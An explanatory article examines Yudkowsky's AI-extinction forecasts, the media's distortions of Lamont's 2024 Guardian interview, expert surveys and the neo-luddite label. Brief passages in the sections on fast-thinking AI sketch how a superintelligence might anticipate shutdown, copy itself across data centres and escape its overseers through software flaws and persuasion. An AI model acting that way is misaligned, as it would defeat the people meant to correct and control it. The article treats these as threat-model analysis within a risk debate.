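# Tom Lamont's 2024 Guardian article and Eliezer Yudkowsky's five-year extinction timeline

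## What Yudkowsky had predicted before the interview

On 17 February 2024 the Guardian published Tom Lamont's feature on critics of AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned for about twenty years that AI may wipe out humanity. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) quotes him as saying that our remaining timeline "looks more like five years than 50 years". By then Yudkowsky had been predicting dates for the end of the world, on and off, for a quarter of a century, and some had already passed.

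When TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), its editors introduced him as a decision theorist, someone who studies how a rational agent should choose, and said he had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, originally as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also started LessWrong, a web forum whose members do much of the arguing about his forecasts.

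Superintelligence, in this debate, means an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A timeline is a forecast of when an AI event, such as superintelligence or human extinction, will happen. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The probability of doom is the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, whenever it happens.

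Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky expect AI to cause upheaval on broadly similar schedules but disagree about the outcome. Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, running to the end of 2044, on whether AI will transform the world economy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* reports that Karnofsky expects dramatic change but is undecided whether it will be good or bad. Yudkowsky is close to certain that it will kill everyone.

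Yudkowsky has generally been more willing to predict doom than to give a date for it. In 2008, according to a reader's comment under Caplan (2017), he took $10 from the reader and promised to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligence without aligning it and the world survived. Ignoring interest, he could expect to gain from those terms only if he thought the chance of ever having to pay was below 1 percent. The deal has no deadline. Caplan (2016) reprinted a challenge in which Yudkowsky listed his premises for doom, starting with the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal, and asked which of them Caplan denied. The opening of that challenge doesn't give a date either.

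### Forecasts that came due

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected Yudkowsky's early forecasts that gave dates in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The oldest concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that someone would then misuse it, and that it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. He wanted superintelligence to come first because he saw it as the only defence. As Garfinkel understands it, this argument was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute, which at first set out to build a powerful AI itself.

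Yudkowsky's dates for that AI were also early. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalls owning a T-shirt around 1999 that was spray-painted "Singularity 2005". He describes 2005 as a target and says the right forecast at the time would have been "I don't know". In 2001 he predicted more definitely that his small team's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

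In 2008, Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI progress would unfold, rather than when. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with modest computing power finding a few deep insights and writing a program able to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion would follow, with AIs driving rapid progress by doing the research to build better AIs. He pointed out that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks the following decade favored Hanson's view. He also makes a fair point about the genome, which is that the program for a mind could be short and computing power could still be the bottleneck. He is less convincing when he says Yudkowsky allowed that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little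 more than a week. In the reply Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said the figure did not sound right except at the tail end, after some years of build-up and once the AI had nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky recalls that his probability of doom was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. Garfinkel describes it as virtually 100 percent by 2022.

Garfinkel said he had picked the bad predictions on purpose, that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and that there was about a 50 percent chance he would later want to correct something in the post. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still give his worldview a good deal of weight after correcting for that. Garfinkel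 answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have probabilities that others should adopt. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, explained why the exact probability matters. If AI doom is 99.99 percent likely, work to prevent extinction by pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000; if doom is less than 50 percent likely, that work loses less than half its value.

Garfinkel's argument is stronger than Ngo's when a forecast names a year. Ngo was defending Yudkowsky as a source of ideas, and he too would discount Yudkowsky's figures.

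Yudkowsky had expected his own team's AI years too early, but he also underestimated another team's progress. In 2016 he bet thousands of dollars that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, would not win its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and he lost. He did better in a 2021 bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to Longterm Wiki, Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 above 16 percent, and it did reach that standard. A forecast of about one in six earns only modest credit when the event happens, though more than a lower forecast would.

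### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether humanity would survive until 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, since Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not under human control has ended the world by then. Caplan wins if flesh-and-blood people are still living on the Earth's surface when that date comes.

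Doubling your money in thirteen years is a real return of about 5.5 percent a year (2^(1/13) − 1), so Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

What does the bet imply about Yudkowsky's beliefs? Call the chance of extinction before 2030 p, and the real interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow r. He breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

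If r is zero, p is 50 percent, which is how the blogger Scott Alexander read the bet in *Biological Anchors* (2022), adding that Yudkowsky had not been totally serious. If r is 2 percent, p falls to about 35 percent. If r is 5.5 percent, p is zero and the bet is an ordinary loan. The economist Scott Sumner said much the same in the comments, arguing that without the public debate the bet is just a loan.

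Yudkowsky warned against reading much into the bet, writing that it did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two large bets, one of them against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning. The joke was to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. But Yudkowsky also wrote that when he imagined what to ask of this lucky streak, the world not ending before 2030 had seemed "the most I could reasonably ask". This is only a hint that he expected short timelines.

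For years nobody else would take the pessimist's side of the bet. Then Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn had accepted the same terms, for $250 against $500. Caplan still scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI. With under four years to run, the bet would earn him a real return of more than 18 percent a year.

### The biological anchors dispute

Yudkowsky's fullest statement on timelines is an attack on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using quantities from biology as "anchors". These ranged from the computation a human brain performs to the total performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected when developers would be able to afford that much computation, given growing budgets,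 cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. She estimated a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) with an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988. That year the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in hardware, and forecast strong AI for about 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, close to his prediction, but strong AI did not. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on the supply of computing power, how fast researchers learn to build minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Only the supply of computing power is easy to graph, and ignorance of either of the other factors is enough to make the forecast fail. He expected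 engineers to find a method that needed less computing power than the one Cotra had used for her estimate. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's old rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, which is roughly where Cotra's median put it.

Yudkowsky wrote that he considered naming years harmful and had never tried to force a median estimate out of himself, but that his behaviour seemed to reveal one "well before 2050". Elsewhere in the dialogue he said that if the world ended while AI developers were still using today's training methods, it had "probably ended before say 2040(???)".

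Critics reply that these hints imply a median near 2040. Cotra put the chance by then at roughly 25 percent. If Yudkowsky put it at 50 percent, the critics have a point that the gap was small for so scornful an attack. But his 2040 date was conditional on no new paradigm arriving first, and he never endorsed it as his median.

Karnofsky made a different objection in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), arguing that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would reach transformative AI. He valued Cotra's method for setting bounds on timelines but did not think it identified a specific year, as he made plain in the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

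Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found fault with both sides. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Overall, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what her model required, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives 2030.

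Yudkowsky was therefore right that the 2050 estimate was too late. His main reason held up less well. He had expected a new paradigm to invalidate the calculation, but none had appeared, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure. Alexander credits him with the broader argument that either current methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones before 2050. The first of these happened.

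### The TIME essay and the airstrike passage

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, as he explained in TIME on 29 March.

Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave no year. The closest he came was to write that the field had needed more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and that making superintelligence safe could well take at least half as long, with no second try after a failure. He also gave no date in a roundtable whose transcript the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published. He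 said there that ChatGPT as it stood would probably not kill anyone, and that engineers would keep pushing for that very reason.

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he said, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

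Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. On 31 March Yudkowsky replied that he had proposed nothing of the kind and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. For a precedent he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He also said that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He expected everyone to die. (He would return to the wording of the passage in 2024.)

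Yudkowsky's clarification answers the charge about first use, but one commenter in the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that he was still asking governments to commit in advance to attacking other countries, including nuclear powers. Other critics argue that a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would probably take the ultimatum for a bluff, hide its data centres and speed up its research. The allies would then have to back down or bomb it and risk a nuclear war. The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a weak precedent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Yudkowsky openly accepts the risk, which is hard to fault if the probability of doom is near 100 percent. Someone who puts that probability at a few percent, as Garfinkel did for this century, has far less reason to accept it.

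## The article's forecast, its scenario and its luddite label

Yudkowsky hedged his forecast heavily. According to Slashdot's *'Luddite' Tech-Skeptics See Bad AI Outcomes for Labor*, which quotes the article at length, he said he would give numbers only if someone "put me to a wall" and "forced me to put probabilities on things". He had "a sense" that our remaining timeline "looks more like five years than 50 years", but added, "Could be two years, could be 10."

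The most lurid words in the article are Lamont's own. He writes that "rebellious self-aware machines" will murder everyone we know and love, and that AIs will soon become a "God-level super-intelligence". beSpacific's *Humanity's remaining timeline?* reprints a passage in which he also tells readers to think of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. These lines are a poor guide to Yudkowsky's argument, though they may be a fair summary of a long conversation. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that an AI needn't hate people to kill them, since it could have other uses for their atoms. Such a machine doesn't have to be self-aware or rebel. The machines in *The Matrix* also keep people alive, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to kill them.

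### What the remark leaves open

Lamont explains "remaining timeline" as the time until "the machine-wrought end of all things", which most readers would take to mean extinction. Yudkowsky doesn't name the event in the words Lamont quotes. He could also have meant the day someone switches on a superintelligence that nobody can stop, after which he would regard humanity as lost even if people lived on for a while. If that happened in 2033 and the superintelligence killed everyone in 2036, the forecast of at most ten years would be right only on the second reading.

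Yudkowsky did not say how likely any of the dates was. "More like five years than 50" is a loose comparison. Anything under 27.5 years is closer to five than to 50 by subtraction. By ratio, which is more natural for rough guesses, the cutoff is √(5 × 50), or about 16 years. His range of two to ten years is tighter, but he attached no probability to it. Five years could have been his median forecast, the most likely date, or a round number that meant "soon".

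It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky was assuming that nobody stops AI development. He spoke of our "current" remaining timeline, which suggests that he was. This makes little difference to his own outlook, because he thought a halt unlikely and gave humanity only "a shred of a chance", as HOLO records. But someone who expects governments to step in could accept the forecast as conditional and still expect to be alive in 2034.

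### The fast-thinking civilisation

Yudkowsky told Lamont not to imagine one artificial brain in a box. He should picture "an alien civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than us", spread over a great many boxes. (In TIME the aliens had thought millions of times faster.)

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human does about 2.7 years of human thinking in a day and six weeks' worth in an hour. Suppose engineers notice something odd in a system's logs in the morning and decide eight hours later to switch the system off. By then the AI has had the equivalent of eleven months to foresee the decision and prepare for it. Copies of the AI can also work on separate parts of a plan and share what they learn. If they run in many data centres, switching off one centre achieves little, so people would have to find every copy and shut them all down at nearly the same moment.

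A thousandfold speed-up is modest by the standards of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. They make the case in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the advantage would be

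10^9 / (10^3 × 10^2) = 10^4

or 10,000 times human speed. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a bound on what is physically possible. It doesn't tell us how fast any actual AI thinks, or when anyone will build one like this.

Speed is a secondary part of Yudkowsky's theory. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster ones, and pointed out that humans, the planet's dominant species, did not evolve the fastest neurons. He wrote that humans who only thought faster would not be superintelligences, but that faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. The aliens in the Guardian article are likewise best read as a teaching aid.

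### Can the rest of the world keep up?

Thinking is only part of what it takes to change the world. Someone also has to run experiments, build factories and make chips, and none of these gets a thousand times faster because the planner does. If a share s of a project's time can't be shortened, then thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/1000)

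The project finishes only about twice as fast if experiments take up half of its time, and about ten times as fast if they take up a tenth. The number of copies is also limited, because each one needs computing power and the supply of chips is finite.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede the basic point in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, a gain of only a factor of 2.5, because you still spend an hour in the shop. They reply that s is not fixed. A good enough thinker can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many cheap tests at once, or build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, already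 accounted for Mercury's known motion before astronomers tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse.

They also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and finished in thirteen, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. It shows that clever people find ways round bottlenecks, but because it still took thirteen years, it doesn't show that the bottlenecks shrink to almost nothing.

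Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an AI might improve a great deal without new kinds of chip, since it could grow by taking over existing computers. He also argued that evolution did not need an exponential increase in hardware to produce human intelligence, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He admitted that this comparison shows very little about the actual rate of return on larger brains.

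The objection is strongest against a quick extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would need laboratories, factories or people to work for it, all of which are limited by the speed of physical processes. Fast thinking would help it much more in escaping its overseers, since it might need only to find a software flaw, copy itself and persuade a few people. Someone who accepts the objection could therefore agree with Yudkowsky about when humans lose control but expect extinction years later. This makes it important to know whether he meant his timeline to end with the loss of control or with extinction.

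If nobody can control such a system once it is running, people have to act before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky's remedy was to ban training beyond the level of GPT-4, which was eleven months old when the article came out. The ban would have left existing chatbots in service but stopped laboratories from making better ones. It would be awkward to enforce, because developers don't know exactly how capable a system will be until they have trained it. Regulators would have to limit computing power instead, as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME.

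### What the other interviewees wanted

Most of the other people in the article had more immediate worries. Nick Hilton, who hosts a podcast about technology, told Lamont "I feel things fraying", though Slashdot's editors counted him among the optimists. In *Won't somebody please think of the workers*, an episode on Luddism as a labour movement, Hilton asks how to keep changes in work from penalising the poorest. By May 2025 he was gloomier, and wrote in the notes to Podot's *The Ned Ludd Radio Hour* that he felt "radicalised".

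Molly Crabapple, a New York artist, wanted newsrooms to keep using human illustrators. ArtDependence's *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing* (2023) reprints the open letter she organised, which warns that image generators put the partnership between human writers and human illustrators "at risk of extinction". She and Yudkowsky were using "extinction" for very different losses. More than 970 people had signed the letter when Hypebae's *Artists and Writers Unite Against AI-Generated Illustration in Open Letter Petition* reported on it.

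Riley Quinn, of the podcast TrashFuture, warned that when companies present technology as agile and efficient, they usually intend to get round labour regulations. Quinn's colleague Nate Bethea added that people with money at stake will always portray opposition to technology as irrational. Both were urging suspicion more than any particular law. The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. wanted developers to build and deploy technology in ways that are fair to everyone, according to *When AI Dreams Turn to Nightmares*, The Digital Speaker's commentary on the article.

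Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Australia, has the most developed programme. In his Monash Lens article *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, he calls for antitrust law to be used to break up the big technology companies and for public institutions to manage data as a collective good. He also wants democratic control over which technologies society adopts.

Alistair Stewart's views are closer to Yudkowsky's. In May 2023, Stewart, then a 27-year-old master's student, and another campaigner set up a stall with academic papers and chocolate brownies outside Google DeepMind's London offices to call for a pause in AI development. He told Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, that AI was plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change. But he was also concerned about AI's present effects, and said the economy was not ready for the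 disruption it was already causing.

### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines at night between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed two knitting machines in a rage and may never have existed. Sadowski stresses that they were selective, wrecking one owner's machines and sparing another's within a single factory, depending on how each owner treated his workers. Manufacturers had used one of the targets, the gig mill, for more than a century. Trade unions were illegal at the time, as Prospect notes, so workers had few other ways to bargain. The government sent in the army and made frame-breaking punishable by hanging.

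Neo-luddites, who take this history as their model, judge new technology by whom it helps and harms, and claim the right to refuse it. Crabapple told Lamont that bosses had invented the picture of the luddite as a stupid worker who smashes machines. But one Slashdot commenter pointed out that machine-made cloth let poorer people buy decent clothes, and that the Luddites were trying to stop it.

### Does the label fit Yudkowsky?

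The Guardian's headline quoted Yudkowsky's five-year timeline and continued, "meet the neo-luddites warning of an AI apocalypse". Lamont distinguished more carefully between the people he interviewed. He wrote that he had gone looking for "luddites, doomsayers, disruptors and other AI-era sceptics", called Yudkowsky a techno-pessimist, and contrasted his focus on the biggest conceivable threats with the neo-luddites' "ground-level concerns", above all employment. Anyone who read only the headline would think that Crabapple and Hilton were predicting the end of the world, and that Yudkowsky was a neo-luddite.

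The headline's use of "luddite" has some precedent. Maynard (2023), in *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?*, recalls that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in 2015 for raising concerns about AI. Maynard says people often apply the term "neo-luddite" to experts who believe in technology but want to avoid catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky also claims a right to refuse a particular technology. His proposal to bomb rogue data centres is closer to frame-breaking than anything in Crabapple's letter.

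But his reasons differ from those of the Luddites, who objected to what factory owners were doing with machines. Sadowski quotes the historian David Noble's remark that they understood "technology in the present tense". Yudkowsky objects to a machine that doesn't exist yet, and he expects its owners to die with everyone else rather than exploit anybody. He had also spent years hoping to build a superintelligence himself. The label fits him only if it covers anyone who wants to stop a technology, whatever the reason.

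### Allies with different demands

Both camps distrust the AI companies and want them to slow down, and some of their members have since protested together. In February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns mainly about extinction, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Speakers talked about jobs, data and children as well as extinction. One marcher who feared extinction told the reporter that he was no luddite but "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity".

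The alliance was uneasy. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one participant who had come because of extinction complained that the event was mostly about bad billionaires, and doubted that he would attend another with a partner he disliked. On the other side, Malik (2024) criticised existential fears of AI in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, published in the Observer three weeks after Lamont's article. In its headline, the Observer accused tech giants of inciting such fears "to evade scrutiny". That charge may fit executives who warn about AI while selling it, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he wants to forbid their most important product.

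Meeting one camp's demands would also do little for the other. A ban on training beyond GPT-4's level would leave in place the image generators that Crabapple was protesting against. If newsrooms hired only human illustrators, or public institutions took over the data centres, AI developers could still build a superintelligence, and on Yudkowsky's view a publicly owned one would be just as deadly. The two camps also disagree about what AI is. The journalist Brian Merchant, a leading neo-luddite, sees it as part of an old power struggle in which bosses use new machines to deskill workers (Bateman and Merchant, 2026, *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*). On either view, the other camp's main concern, whether superintelligence or wages, is a distraction.

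### What AI researchers expected in January 2024

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) came out the month before the article and reported the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. (This is Harlan Stewart, not the Alistair Stewart whom Lamont interviewed.) The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Yudkowsky's remark has no such explicit condition.

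The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Yudkowsky's five years would end in early 2029, well before the researchers' median date, though they did not rule it out. He was also talking about superintelligence, a later stage than human-level AI. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level. Multiplying this by the 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027 gives about a 1 percent chance of superintelligence by 2029. This estimate is crude, since people who expect human-level AI early may also expect faster progress afterwards, but it shows how far Yudkowsky's view was from the typical researcher's.

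The researchers' dates were not very reliable either. The median date for human-level AI was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 2116. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, and the respondents were experts in AI with no special skill at forecasting.

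Alistair Stewart's figure of 16 percent matches an average in this survey. It is the mean of the probabilities that respondents gave, and not the share of experts who expect extinction. Grace and colleagues asked three versions of the question, each to a different group:

| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
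| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If you trust every respondent equally, the mean is a reasonable way to pool their opinions, and 16 percent is close to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette. But at least half of those who answered the first question said 5 percent or less. The figures in the second row are also higher than those in the first, which is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. Small differences between the probabilities therefore don't mean much.

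Campaigners still exaggerate such numbers. PauseAI (2026) quoted a claim that most experts see a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction if companies build a superintelligence. The question about losing control was the only one of three in the 2023 survey on which a majority of respondents, 51 percent, put the probability at 10 percent or higher. None of the questions concerned the next five years, so even high probabilities would not support Yudkowsky's timeline.

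Few of these researchers would have supported his remedy. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 5 percent chose "much slower" and 30 percent "somewhat slower", while 38 percent chose a faster rate. They might have been more sympathetic to the neo-luddites, since 71 percent thought the prospect of AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

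## How other outlets changed the forecast, and what was clarified

In the days after publication, several news sites rewrote Lamont's article. They relied on the Guardian for what Yudkowsky had said, so they introduced any differences between their versions of the forecast and his quoted words.

### Two years, or five

UNILAD Tech, a British viral-news site, put the low end of Yudkowsky's range in its headline. TweakTown, a computer hardware site, did the same in *Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years*. Only Yudkowsky had given Lamont that range, and the others Lamont spoke to included an illustrator and several podcasters. Someone who saw only TweakTown's headline would think that a group of AI specialists had agreed on two years.

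TweakTown printed the whole quotation further down in its article, including the ten-year figure and Yudkowsky's reluctance to give probabilities. But it garbled the hedge in its subheading by making the forecast itself conditional on giving probabilities, writing that "if they were forced to give probabilities, AI will become so sophisticated" that it could wipe out humanity.

Mustafa's *Expert Warns*, published on the Pakistani technology site Phoneworld, gave the full range of two to ten years and then summed it up: "In simple words, AI could end humanity within two years." That summary uses the lower bound as the estimate.

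These headlines aren't strictly false, because Yudkowsky did say "Could be two years". But he also said "could be 10", so a ten-year headline would have had just as much support. Anyone who remembers the forecast as two years will think it failed in February 2026, even though his original range allowed up to eight more years.

Other outlets repeated the five-year figure without Yudkowsky's doubt about it. HOLO printed the complete quotation, but under the heading "AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years". Someone who read only the heading would believe that Yudkowsky had volunteered a date and stood by it, when he had agreed to give numbers only if forced to. HOLO also described him as "doubling down" on his TIME essay, which is fair for the apocalypse but not for the date, since the essay didn't give one.

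NewsBytes, an Indian news site, called five years the most probable figure, which sounds like a harmless paraphrase. But "more like five years than 50" doesn't identify a most probable date. Suppose Yudkowsky had meant a 10 percent chance of less than two years and a 10 percent chance of more than ten. (He gave no such percentages.) Suppose also that his probabilities form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits guesses made by ratio. His median forecast would then be

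√(2 × 10) ≈ 4.5 years

but the single most probable moment would be only about three years away, because a long tail of late dates pulls the median upwards. Someone with these beliefs could honestly say "more like five" without thinking that five was the likeliest figure. On the same assumptions, the two-year headlines picked out an outcome to which he gave one chance in ten.

### Lamont's narration as Yudkowsky's speech

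Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, put some of Lamont's narration in quotation marks and attributed it to Yudkowsky. The mistake is easy to make because Lamont doesn't mark where he stops paraphrasing Yudkowsky and starts adding his own description. In Slashdot's long extract, Lamont writes that Yudkowsky "explains with real patience" that everyone we know and love will soon be dead, then continues in his own voice about murder by self-aware machines.

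Lamont also sounds much more certain in his narration than Yudkowsky does in his own words. Lamont writes "will soon be dead", while Yudkowsky gives a range and expresses reluctance. A reader who mistook the narration for Yudkowsky's words would think he had predicted without qualification that everyone would soon die, and might dismiss him as melodramatic.

TweakTown made a milder version of the same mistake. It reported that the two men had been discussing how long humanity had until "a Terminator-like apocalypse or Matrix hellscape". Lamont had used those films as a comparison for his readers, but TweakTown presented them as the subject of the interview.

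### Airstrikes, nuclear weapons and the clarification

Many of the retellings brought up the TIME essay as well. It was by far the best-known thing Yudkowsky had written about AI policy. According to Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, a bulletin from MIRI, it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. (Harlan Stewart, who had worked on the survey of AI researchers, had recently joined MIRI's staff.)

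Breitbart said that *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had suggested the nuclear destruction of data centres. Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes, and he later explained that he meant conventional ones. He mentioned nuclear war as a risk governments should be willing to take, and asked them to rank preventing extinction by AI "above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Someone who read only Breitbart would think that Yudkowsky wanted to start a nuclear war, whereas he wanted governments to risk one. People can reasonably find that position appalling too.

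Lamont may have contributed to the confusion. In an aside about techno-pessimists like Yudkowsky, he wrote of confronting the biggest threats "to the point at which our fingers are fumbling for the nuclear codes". This suggests that we would launch the missiles ourselves.

TweakTown overstated Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes. It wrote that he had called for them on data centres "where AIs are trained", which would include every AI company's own buildings. He had wanted states to close those by agreement and to bomb only a data centre that defied the agreement. Mustafa understated his position, writing that he urged "a more thoughtful approach" to developing and deploying AI, which would make readers think he was a cautious regulator. HOLO, describing the same interview, says he advocated an immediate stop.

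Yudkowsky's one clarification in the interview was that he would now word the airstrike passage more carefully. UNILAD judged that this was not a full retraction, and Breitbart reported that he stood by the proposal. The two accounts are compatible, since he could regret the wording and still support the policy. Mustafa, however, wrote that Yudkowsky had "revised his stance on using nuclear weapons" against data centres. Yudkowsky had never proposed using them, and he revised only his choice of words.

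Yudkowsky's longer explanation of the passage dates from March 2023, eleven months before Lamont's article, so it can't be a response to the article or to Breitbart.

### No known response from Yudkowsky or MIRI

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI appears to have commented publicly on the article, its headline or the luddite label, even though Stewart announced in April 2024 that public communication had become MIRI's top priority. Stewart also listed the best of MIRI's media appearances since 2022, and Lamont's interview wasn't among them.

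Lamont's article is also missing from a longer list of "noteworthy" appearances that MIRI kept that spring. The list includes an item from March 2024 and a July 2023 Guardian piece for which Yudkowsky wrote a short essay on how AI might destroy the world. MIRI may have disliked Lamont's article, overlooked it, or thought that a feature with so many other people in it didn't count, so the omission doesn't show what Yudkowsky thought of the label.

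Yudkowsky did complain about a different label, "AI safety", soon afterwards. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) quotes him telling the news site Semafor that "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from making sure that banks' AIs lend fairly. Anyone who accepts that complaint has a similar reason to object to a headline that groups him with Molly Crabapple as "neo-luddites".

### What Slashdot's readers made of it

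Slashdot's editors wrote one of the more careful headlines, saying that tech-skeptics saw bad outcomes "for Labor - and Humanity". Readers left about 200 comments, and some of the first were about whether Yudkowsky deserved a hearing. One reader called him "a clown who has contributed nothing but noise" and his institute a grift. Another disputed that he was an academic.

Lamont had left himself open to this by introducing Yudkowsky as an academic and "a founding figure in the development of human-made artificial intelligences". Researchers founded the field of AI in the 1950s, more than twenty years before Yudkowsky was born, and he works at a nonprofit he started. He was an early figure in the much narrower field of AI alignment.

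A third reader asked a better question: "What's wrong with his argument" about what a superhuman AI would do? People can check an argument without knowing who made it. But the five-year figure came without an argument. Yudkowsky called it "a sense", so readers have to judge it mostly by his expertise and record. The attacks on his credentials, though rude, therefore bear more on his timeline than on his case that superintelligence would be deadly.

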